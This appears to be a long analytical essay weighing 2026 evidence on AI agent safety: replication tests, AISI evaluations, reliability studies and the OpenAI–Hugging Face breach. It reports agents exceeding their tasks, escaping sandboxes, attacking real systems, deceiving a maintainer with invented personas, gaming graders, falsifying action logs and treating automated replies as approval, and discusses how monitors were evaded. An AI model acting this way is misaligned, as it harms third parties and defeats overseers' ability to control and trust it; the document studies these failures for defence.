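Society as a whole could recover from all six events. Exchanges cancelled trades, administrators restarted servers and Maersk rebuilt its network. Because people could wait until afterwards to find a remedy, the cases provide little evidence about harms that nobody can reverse. All six are also failures. Crashes that circuit breakers prevent seldom get official reports, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often the safeguards worked.

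These cases are limited as evidence about agents mainly because none of the programs could adapt. Slammer's author made mistakes in the code that generated random addresses, so many copies could never reach large parts of the internet. The worm had no way to detect this problem, which Moore and colleagues found when they studied it. An agent with a similar fault might have detected that its attempts kept going to the same addresses and rewritten the code. Similarly, if an automatic limit had blocked the orders from Knight's server, the server would not have looked for another route to the market.

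In these incidents, only people planned ways around safeguards. NotPetya's developers designed it to use stolen passwords to spread to patched machines, and Chinese investors sold early because they expected a circuit breaker to halt trading. Patching and the circuit breaker therefore worked less well than they would have against a simple malfunction. Security engineers are used to such opponents but have often failed to stop them.

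## What controlled tests of AI agents show

Agents can look for another route when something blocks them, which the programs in those past failures could not do. Researchers can measure how well agents do this, and the most useful experiments test successive models on the same task or against the same safeguards.

### Self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests leading models. In 2025 it introduced RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself without help. These include obtaining computing power, copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and keeping the copy running. According to the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, models' success rate on such tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The tests took place in controlled settings, and the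 institute judged that models were unlikely to copy themselves successfully in the real world.

A model can do well on the parts and still fail at the whole. Suppose replication takes n steps in a row, a model succeeds at each step with probability p, and it can try each step up to r times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of completing every step is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ʳ)ⁿ

For eight steps, this gives:

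| Success rate per attempt | One try at each step | Three tries at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Practically zero | About 1 in 6 million |
| 60% | 1.7% | 59% |
| 80% | 17% | 94% |
| 95% | 66% | 99.9% |

The number of steps is invented, and real steps vary in difficulty. If the model's success rate on one of the eight stays at 5 per cent and it gets only one try, the whole chain cannot succeed more than 5 per cent of the time, however good the model becomes at the other seven. Defenders can therefore concentrate on a single hard step. They can also prevent second and third tries, for example by closing an account after one suspicious application. But the table also shows that a reassuring result can quickly go out of date, because moderate improvement at every step greatly raises the success rate for the whole sequence.

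In October 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published newer tests of whether AI models could find poorly secured household devices, copy themselves onto them and continue spreading without human help. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, small by current standards, could complete many of the steps but struggled to finish the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models finished it in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* adds that a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Anthropic said that no fully autonomous replicator existed yet, but forecast that small models would be able to replicate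 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

Critics dispute the word "self-replicate" on the grounds that the experiments were simplified and the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The second objection matters more, because whoever hosts the model could shut down copies that don't carry their own weights. Anthropic expected replicators that do carry their own weights to arrive slightly later.

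This failure belongs to an old class, the computer worm, and Anthropic's advice to secure weak devices is equally old. Anthropic also expects such systems to spread slowly, which ought to help defenders. But in the worm equation, the outcome depends on how fast the infection spreads relative to how fast devices are cleaned, and many household devices have nobody responsible for cleaning them. Hardly anyone maintains a cheap television box, for example. Suppose that, without cleaning, infections doubled every week, thousands of times more slowly than Slammer's. Owners would have to clean each device within about ten days on average for the infection to die out. If they took a year, 97 per cent of vulnerable devices would end up infected.

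GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, and AISI found that it performs about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This lag is within the range Bengio and colleagues estimated for open-weight models.

### Attacking targets outside the task

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) describes a test of OpenAI's new flagship model before its public release. Researchers asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and watched whether it attacked anything else. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. The researchers turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, to measure what the model would attempt if nothing intervened.

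OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Nobody had requested these attacks, which involved deceiving simulated software developers.

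AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. This counts against Ghosh's view that such behaviour is a specification failure. A vague instruction may explain some of the runs, but if it were the only cause, the clearer wording should have ended the attacks.

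Astra also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. The problem is familiar to organisations that use approval forms, and the fix is simple. A program outside the model can refuse to continue until a named person signs, and Astra's habit of asking helps because it gives the program a request to hold for signature. The older comparison with scripts doesn't fit as well here, because a script doesn't notice a flaw in its authorisation and proceed anyway. Astra's behaviour is closer to that of a contractor who exploits a careless email from a client.

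#### Two sets of tests, two rankings

OpenAI's own tests rank the models in the opposite order. The software security vendor Socket, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for Astra. OpenAI also reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or circumvent controls in realistic workplace settings.

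Both results could be accurate. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the favourable one, but the results more likely differ because the tests put the models in different situations and each model behaves differently across them. This weakens the premise that organisations grant power to AI agents only after the agents have proved reliable. A company choosing between Sol and Astra could cite published evidence for either choice, and its own use may resemble neither test.

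A measured rate of 0 per cent also does not rule out misbehaviour. If an agent misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n, so a clean record over 1,000 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, the agent could fail 3,000 times in a million tasks. Ordinary software has the same problem, but a tester can at least expect it to respond to the same input in the same way.

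### A simulated network built to resist attack

AISI's hardest test comes closest to the experiment needed to check the third premise. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network's design had passed a security review and that nobody had deliberately planted a route for attackers. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

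GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, solved it in all 12 attempts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, a typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours. GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

A sudden jump in ability would count against the normal technology view. The change from no successes to only successes looks like such a jump, but it may partly result from scoring a long attack as a single pass or fail. In the replication table, raising the success rate per attempt from 60 to 95 per cent raises the chance of completing eight steps from 1.7 to 66 per cent, although the underlying improvement is gradual. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used current commercial software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, recorded more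 gradual progress. Astra improved substantially on easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none in the top category.

The explanation makes little difference to someone running the network, because the controls that stopped one model failed against its successor, sooner than the experts who designed them had expected. The continuity hypothesis holds in a weak form, since AISI had seen earlier models solve easier networks. But those results did not enable the institute to predict when a model would solve this one.

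The result is weaker evidence about defence in depth as a whole. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that it provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Fifteen hours would give such a team time to act. The models also ran without their cyber safeguards, and the simulation was not a perfect copy of a working company. But Haigh thought that many real networks might be less secure than the simulated one.

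Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a view almost the same as the practitioners', that the tools and standards that can protect the country already exist and only the urgency is new. The recommended measures include removing unnecessary internet access, keeping tested backups, taking old systems offline and dealing with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". The last of these is a larger change than it sounds, because few organisations could repair software that fast by asking the same staff to hurry. They would need to automate more of the work, as network operators did after Slammer.

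### Reliability as distinct from accuracy

Narayanan and Kapoor have helped to test one of their own premises. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, with Narayanan among the co-authors, measured whether agents become more dependable as they become more capable. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries:

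- consistency, which is behaving the same way when repeating the same task;
- robustness, which is coping with faults, changed formats and reworded instructions;
- predictability, which is giving confidence ratings that match the actual chance of success;
- safety, which is keeping violations rare and their consequences small.

Twelve metrics make up the four dimensions. The metric for consistent outcomes shows how the researchers separated reliability from accuracy. They ran each task five times and recorded the share of successes, p. A task's score is

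(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Imagine two agents that are both right 60 per cent of the time. The first always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, so p is either 1 or 0 and the score is a perfect 1. The second solves every task in three runs out of five. Its score is (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and handling files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

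The average hides differences that matter for safeguards. Recent models rated their own confidence more accurately and broke fewer rules. They handled technical faults well, but some could still fail after a harmless rewording of an instruction. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task.

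This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that an agent can be capable without being reliable, but not their expectation that organisations will wait for reliability. Rabanser and colleagues open with cases in which organisations did not wait. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues also note that coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable, because a person reviews their output. A company that removes the reviewer to save time loses that protection.

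#### What the reliability scores leave out

Rabanser and colleagues used one setup for each benchmark. They included only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. A language model judged the safety violations, which introduces mistakes. The study does not cover attacks or misaligned goals, and the researchers warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share.

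The fault robustness metric rewards an agent for trying another way when a tool fails. Users want this when a search engine is down, but if a payment site declines a card, the same persistence could lead the agent to use the employer's account instead. A broken tool and a deliberate barrier can look alike to the agent, so developers who train only for completing the task may be training agents to get round safeguards. A clear message that the block is intentional would help an aligned agent but would not restrain a misaligned one.

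Reliability engineers traditionally estimate the probability that a system will work without failure for a given time under given conditions. This requires a definition of failure, a known pattern of use and limits on the operating environment, and the paper's appendix concedes that agents lack all three. They may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and they encounter websites, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. The researchers therefore offer working measurements and hope that formal methods will follow, as they did for software. Until then, nobody can supply the failure rates required for calculations about layered safeguards, which weakens the third premise even for agents that have no tendency to misbehave.

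### Twenty researchers against six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents connected to email, a chat server and their own virtual machines. Benchmarks, by contrast, usually give an agent one user and one task. Some of the researchers made ordinary requests and others tried to break the system. Four agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

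The paper documents eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and consumed resources in loops. Unsafe practices also passed from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported completing a task when the machine's state showed it had not.

Permissions explain much of this. The researchers let the agents run any command on their machines and edit their own operating instructions, and gave some of them administrator rights. The software, an open-source program called OpenClaw, gives an agent on a personal computer access to all the owner's files by default. But a practitioner could fairly object that no competent company would grant the permissions the researchers did.

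One case fits that explanation less well. A researcher wanted an agent to keep something confidential. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email client, without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. An ordinary script with no delete command would have stopped with an error. The agent had permission to disable the client but didn't understand that doing so was excessive and useless.

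The study shows that these failures happen but not how often, because the researchers were looking for failures and did not count comparable attempts. They also report successes, including an agent that refused to help fake the sender of an email. Most actions began with a human request, and the agents rarely used the functions that would have let them work unprompted, partly because those functions were faulty. The paper is therefore better evidence about agents with too many permissions and confusion over who has authority than about agents acting on their own. Agents built on later models may take more initiative.

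### Familiar failures, uneven remedies

Most of the failures in these experiments fit a known class, as the first premise requires, but engineers cannot always work out from the class what to repair.

| Failure in the tests | Nearest older class | Does the older remedy carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent runs a destructive command | Excess permission | Yes: least privilege |
| An agent repeats an action endlessly | Runaway process | Yes: limits on time and spending |
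| An agent obeys somebody who is not its owner | Missing identity check | Mostly, if a program outside the model does the checking |
| An agent reports success after failing | Silent failure | Mostly: check the machine's state, not the report |
| An agent copies itself to other devices | Computer worm | Partly: an agent may adapt to a device its developers never saw |
| Text in an email or web page redirects an agent | Untrusted input | Partly: the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data |
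| An agent attacks a target outside its task | Contractor exceeding authority | Partly: access limits help, but clear instructions are not enough |

The untrusted input row is the most instructive because the agent risk closely resembles an older software risk. For decades, attackers have typed database commands into boxes meant for names and addresses. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models receive both as text in the same context. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), current models do not reliably tell them apart, and the problem is worse for agents because their tasks include reading strangers' emails and web pages.

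In a benchmark of 1,054 test cases that Syed and colleagues review, an agent based on GPT-4 followed planted instructions about a quarter of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, and OpenAI reports that Astra resists such instructions significantly better than Sol. But training only makes these attacks less likely to succeed, and an attacker can keep trying. Database programmers, by contrast, made the equivalent attack impossible for any query written in the safe way.

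Engineers can still limit what a redirected agent can do. An agent that reads strangers' emails but cannot send anything or spend money is a much smaller problem. This is least privilege again, and it works even if the flaw in the model remains. However, it also removes much of the reason for having an agent. So there is less need for a new class of risk than threshold proponents might expect, but practitioners tend to understate how much new remedies are needed.

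### How test conditions distort the results

Results from tests without safeguards are harder to apply to released products. In AISI's July 2026 tests, agents attacked outside targets and reached real third parties. The software developer Simon Willison found this entirely unsurprising because the agents had internet access and no cyber classifiers. His point also applies to the Astra simulation, since the released product would have tried to block the attacks. Still, tests without safeguards are the more realistic ones for some situations, because developers run models with fewer safeguards before release, and an attacker who steals a model or retrains an open-weight one can remove them.

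Artificial environments can overstate or understate what agents can do. A simulated network may have no staff watching it, which makes an attack easier than it would be in a company. Evaluators also cap the computing power an agent may use, and AISI found that agents can complete harder tasks when the cap is raised. It regards its Zero Energy results as a minimum partly for this reason. AISI also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so agents may score well without having the skill being tested.

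The hardest problem is that models sometimes notice they are in a test. In April 2026 AISI described a sandboxed OpenClaw agent that, despite countermeasures, worked out the institute's name, reconstructed some of its research activity and inferred the identity of a human operator. AISI calls awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its Astra result. A model that suspects a simulation might attack more freely because nobody can be hurt, which would make the 29.2 per cent figure too high, or behave better because someone is watching, which would make it too low. It is impossible to tell which from the figure alone. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

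Researchers can reduce this problem by making tests more realistic, or by looking for signs of test awareness inside the model instead of relying on its written output. Failures that nobody has seen yet are harder to test for. AISI based its Astra test on past incidents, and it calls finding new kinds of failure in advance an urgent and open technical question. The continuity hypothesis depends on the answer, because a weak early version of a dangerous behaviour gives a warning only if somebody is testing for it or happens to notice it.

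## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

AISI's attacks were simulated, but in 2026 agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached real outside systems while their developers were testing them. These incidents are messier evidence than an experiment, because nobody held the safeguards fixed and much of the information comes from the companies responsible. But they tested whole organisations, including the staff who were supposed to notice them.

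### How the Hugging Face breach unfolded

The behaviour began in training, two months before the breach. In May and June OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, including an internal model it never intended to release. On 12 May, according to OpenAI, one agent left a note on a shared server asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet from an environment that should have had no internet access. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the managers who handled the next stage did not know how much the agents were communicating.

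By 4 July the agents were using the shared server so heavily that it stopped working. The security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials, blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the server. The rebuild also erased the agents' messages. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations without realizing that agents in separate sandboxes had been cooperating.

The evaluation behind the breach was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left out many of the safeguards it applies to released products. It launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July, according to Greenblatt, who investigated the breach with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. Some of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for ways to cheat, they found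 traces of other agents, and that evening one of them started a new message board. More than 50 agents were using it within hours. About 1,200 had joined by 13 July, and they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they did not need to steal the answers. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them worked on ways to fool this check. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find records of other test runs, which they expected to reveal how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

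On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon, about 700 agents were taking part in an attack on the company, and on 12 July they gained extensive access to its systems. Activity then fell sharply, although OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack. Greenblatt and his colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of useful findings and to many agents' runs ending, including those of the agents coordinating the attack.

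Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's first alert came on 19 July. By then, agents had gone on to gain administrator control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on 21 July.

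Independent evidence covers only part of these events. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. They worked at its offices for six days, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their findings, but the investigators state that they disclosed any important removals. Their account of the attack on Hugging Face is therefore fairly strong evidence, but the accounts of the earlier training and the later attack on OpenAI's own network come only from OpenAI. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the later attack probably the most alarming part of the episode, partly because no outsider has published an assessment of it.

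### The other incidents

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

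In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox, since they already had the internet access they used.

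Anthropic and Meta disclosed breaches of their own within days of OpenAI's disclosure, both apparently smaller, according to CBS News. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic said its models had entered three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Researchers later found roughly 18,000 messages that OpenAI agents had been leaving on an obscure German wiki since May, where some of the agents discussed how to cheat in evaluations.

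### Why the incidents do not give a failure rate

It is tempting to count these cases and conclude that agents are becoming more dangerous, or that serious failures are still rare. But the number of incidents that become public depends on much more than the agents' behaviour. In simplified form, it is

D = N × p × d × s

The number of disclosed incidents depends on the number of runs, the chance of a breach in each run, the chance that somebody detects the breach, and the chance that the developer then discloses it. Outsiders usually know only the number of disclosed incidents. Suppose a company discloses five. If it did a million runs and half of all breaches became public, the chance of a breach in each run would be 1 in 100,000. If it did 100,000 runs and only one breach in twenty became public, the chance would be 1 in 1,000, a hundred times as high.

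The cluster of disclosures in July and August may also reflect d more than p. Developers had a strong reason to search their records after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic found incidents that were months old when it searched.

AISI did publish the number of runs in its test. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (about 21 per cent) and Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3 per cent). But the runs were not independent, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Most of the actions also came from a single agent's sustained activity. These figures describe one challenge in one configuration, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

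### The competing explanations

The security explanation is that the operators gave agents dangerous abilities and then failed to contain or watch them. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the threat intelligence firm Recorded Future, argues that the agents mostly used techniques familiar from human attackers, but that it was new for agents to choose and combine the steps themselves over several days. Recorded Future accepts that OpenAI may have needed to remove the models' behavioural safeguards to measure their full ability, but argues that OpenAI should then have compensated with stricter network isolation, separate credentials, limits on computing power, live monitoring and automatic shutdown.

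Nathan Hamiel, who directs research at the security firm Kudelski Security, wrote *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* (2026) two days after OpenAI's disclosure, when few details were available. He stresses that the attack was noisy, with more than 17,000 recorded events, and argues that defenders can use such noise to catch similar attacks. He also expects agents to keep straying from their assigned targets, so his advice to design for the unexpected holds even if this breach wasn't unusual. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more weight on the warning signs that OpenAI saw and missed.

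Ciaran Martin, who compared rogue agents to unsupervised children, thinks "fears of AI-induced cyber-Armageddon are overdone". His Oxford colleagues Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez quote him with approval in *Is AI becoming feral?* but are less confident in standard methods. They warn that a hurried repair can push unwanted behaviour where it is harder to see. In a mild example, OpenAI rebuilt its server in early July and erased the agents' messages before the people in charge understood that the messages mattered.

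The alignment explanation focuses on what the agents did once they had the opportunity. Greenblatt and his colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway. The agents expected the research into cheating to be useful and tended to help their "peers". On this view, better containment would not fix the underlying problem. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that the breach was clear evidence that nobody knows how to build such systems safely. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

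The economist Joshua Gans, a former optimist, had argued that governments should wait for real signs of harm before slowing AI down. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) says that the METR investigation has now provided those signs.

OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Narayanan and Kapoor call the incidents primarily a security story in *AI as Normal Technology*. They think known control methods would have prevented the breach, but they do not consider control a solved problem.

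#### The language of the dispute

Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Patel described the agents' message boards as a series of secret AI civilisations. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called this dangerously misleading, and the AI critic Gary Marcus agreed with him in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026). Seth's objection is compatible with treating the breach as serious, since he also thought that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that developers needed to massively improve their sandboxes and evaluations.

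Higgins (2026) goes further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, arguing that the agents were not "cheating" or "hacking" but following a logical path that their developers had failed to close. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that the agents used other people's credentials and exploited previously unknown flaws, and that some of their reasoning described the attack as unauthorised. Such text does not prove that a model understands anything as a person does, but it matters for safeguard design that an agent can produce a correct statement of the rule and then break it.

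### Comparing the explanations with the evidence

| Question | Hugging Face breach | AISI's test | Which explanation the answer favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would ordinary precautions have stopped it? | Probably, if someone had been monitoring the agents | Almost certainly, by limiting internet access | Security |
| Did agents persist when blocked? | Yes, although some refused to take part | Yes, in the most serious case | Alignment |
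| Did the aim come from the assigned task? | Yes, although some agents took on other agents' goals | Yes | Fits both |
| How long did it go unseen? | OpenAI noticed eight days after the break-in and two months after the first signs | Up to three days | Mostly security |
| Was the harm reversible? | Mostly, except for the exposure of private data | AISI found no real-world harm | Fits both |

#### Would ordinary precautions have stopped it?

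The security explanation is strongest for AISI's test. AISI already applies fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, but in this one it gave agents open internet access so they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision soon enough. A list of permitted sites would probably have prevented the incident, and live monitoring could have stopped it sooner.

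OpenAI offers evidence that its existing safeguards would have helped in the Hugging Face breach. The instructions and software around its models in ChatGPT can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI later ran on records of the attack would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI's current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

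These results support the practitioners' view, but OpenAI has an interest in showing customers that its products are safer than its laboratory. There are also other reasons to give each result slightly less weight.

The hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when there are many agents. Suppose that, without safeguards, one agent in 50 would attack outside systems, or 600 of 30,000. With a hundredfold reduction, the expected number is six. If the agents act independently, the chance that none attacks is (1 − 1/5,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.25 per cent. One attack is likely to do much less damage than 600, unless the agent can share its discovery with the others. In this breach, most of the attackers became involved through such sharing.

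The automatic reviewer's task was easier than it would have been in July, because OpenAI ran it on a record of past actions and the agents could not respond to it. If the reviewer had blocked an action at the time, the agents might have tried another. This limitation matters less for an alert that leads a person to end the run, because a stopped agent cannot adapt.

The claim about monitoring is about OpenAI's current system, not the one it had before the breach. During its investigation, OpenAI also used what it knew about the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. A similar system might have been less effective against a kind of misconduct nobody had seen before.

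Even with these discounts, the existing monitors would probably have limited the damage if OpenAI had run them on the evaluation and acted on the alerts. The noise that Hamiel describes would have given the monitors plenty to detect. It is less clear whether the sandbox should have contained the agents. Bitdefender, a security firm, argues that OpenAI failed to isolate its testing system and should be held responsible. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox, which the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. The episode therefore supports practitioners more on detecting escapes than on containing capable agents.

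#### Did the agents persist when blocked?

When OpenAI repaired its server in early July, the security team removed credentials, closed a known weakness and wiped the message board. A script that relied on the old weakness would have stopped working, but agents regained internet access and started a new board on 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild.

One explanation is that training had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them and sent unauthorised messages during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Training also rewarded some of the probing. Repairing the server therefore left the tendency in the model, which supports the alignment explanation. The security explanation is that OpenAI repaired the flaw but kept the design, because the rebuilt server still connected agents to one another and to the internet. Both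 explanations are probably right, and together they show why the repair failed so quickly.

The design of the test also made persistence more likely. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

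(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An easy remedy, therefore, is for developers to remove broken tasks and reward agents for reporting that a task is impossible, as OpenAI now plans to do. But AISI's test suggests that this would not be enough. Some of AISI's agents had been wrongly led to believe that they could not succeed without going beyond the task, but others took unsanctioned actions even though they had all the instructions they needed.

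Some of the OpenAI agents called the attack unethical and left the message board. Others objected to a plan to email the owner of a dataset, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. So alignment training had some effect, but it was fragile. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as permission and continued.

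Greenblatt and his colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the message board while the attack was growing, and that over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. A developer whose defence in depth counted each agent's restraint as a separate safeguard would have been badly wrong, because one source of influence overcame nearly all of them. The obvious remedy for this common-cause failure is to keep agents from communicating unless their task requires it, which OpenAI had intended to do.

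#### Did the aim come from the assigned task?

Most of the evidence suggests that the agents were trying to complete the tasks they had been set. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* describes the episode as obedience rather than rebellion, because the agents broke their containment to do better at their task. The article defines agency as the ability to originate one's own goals, and argues that these systems lack it. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer who helped reconstruct the attack, similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). AISI also found that its agents were trying to complete the challenge.

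This is good evidence that the models had no secret ambitions, but few arguments about misaligned AI depend on such ambitions. The paperclip maximiser, for example, also starts with an assigned goal. Someone whose systems an agent has broken into may not care whether the agent was following an instruction.

Some of the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach also strayed from the assignment. Agents helped others with tasks that were not their own, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail. While it was active, one coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Greenblatt and his colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to it. An agent can therefore acquire an aim that no person gave it, even though every agent began with a task from OpenAI.

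The Social Europe article proposes a test of agency based on whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values. The agents that declined to join the attack come closer to passing this test than the article's argument suggests, but they were refusing other agents, not the people who had set the task.

The agents' aims came from their tasks, which fits both explanations and so doesn't favor either. This is useful to practitioners because it suggests better instructions, solvable tests and clear limits, and alignment researchers can take it as evidence that even an ordinary task can lead to a serious attack.

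#### How long did the behaviour go unseen?

At OpenAI, 68 days passed between the first message on 12 May and the alert on 19 July. The alert came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face, where the recorded attack had ended on 13 July. AISI detected its agents' unsanctioned activity faster. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring flagged it on the morning of 28 July. Staff had stopped every run within an hour.

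The delay at OpenAI mostly supports the security explanation, because the agents were not especially well hidden. People at the company saw warning signs in May, an entire server failed in July, and the relevant monitors existed but were not running on the evaluation. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, drew a stricter lesson from the incidents, saying that established security fundamentals remain essential but that detection after the fact will not be enough (UKTN, 2026).

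The same history poses a problem for the continuity hypothesis. The behaviour first appeared in a weak form, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. An agent asking for a missing file in May was much less dangerous than hundreds of agents attacking a company in July. But OpenAI did not use the weeks in between to correct the problem. An early sign is useful only if it reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to stop the work.

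There are also hints that detection could become harder. At least a fifth of the agents in the METR investigation's dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained records that agents had falsified, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to deceive the scoring system, not the people supervising them, but a monitor that reads the same records could also be deceived.

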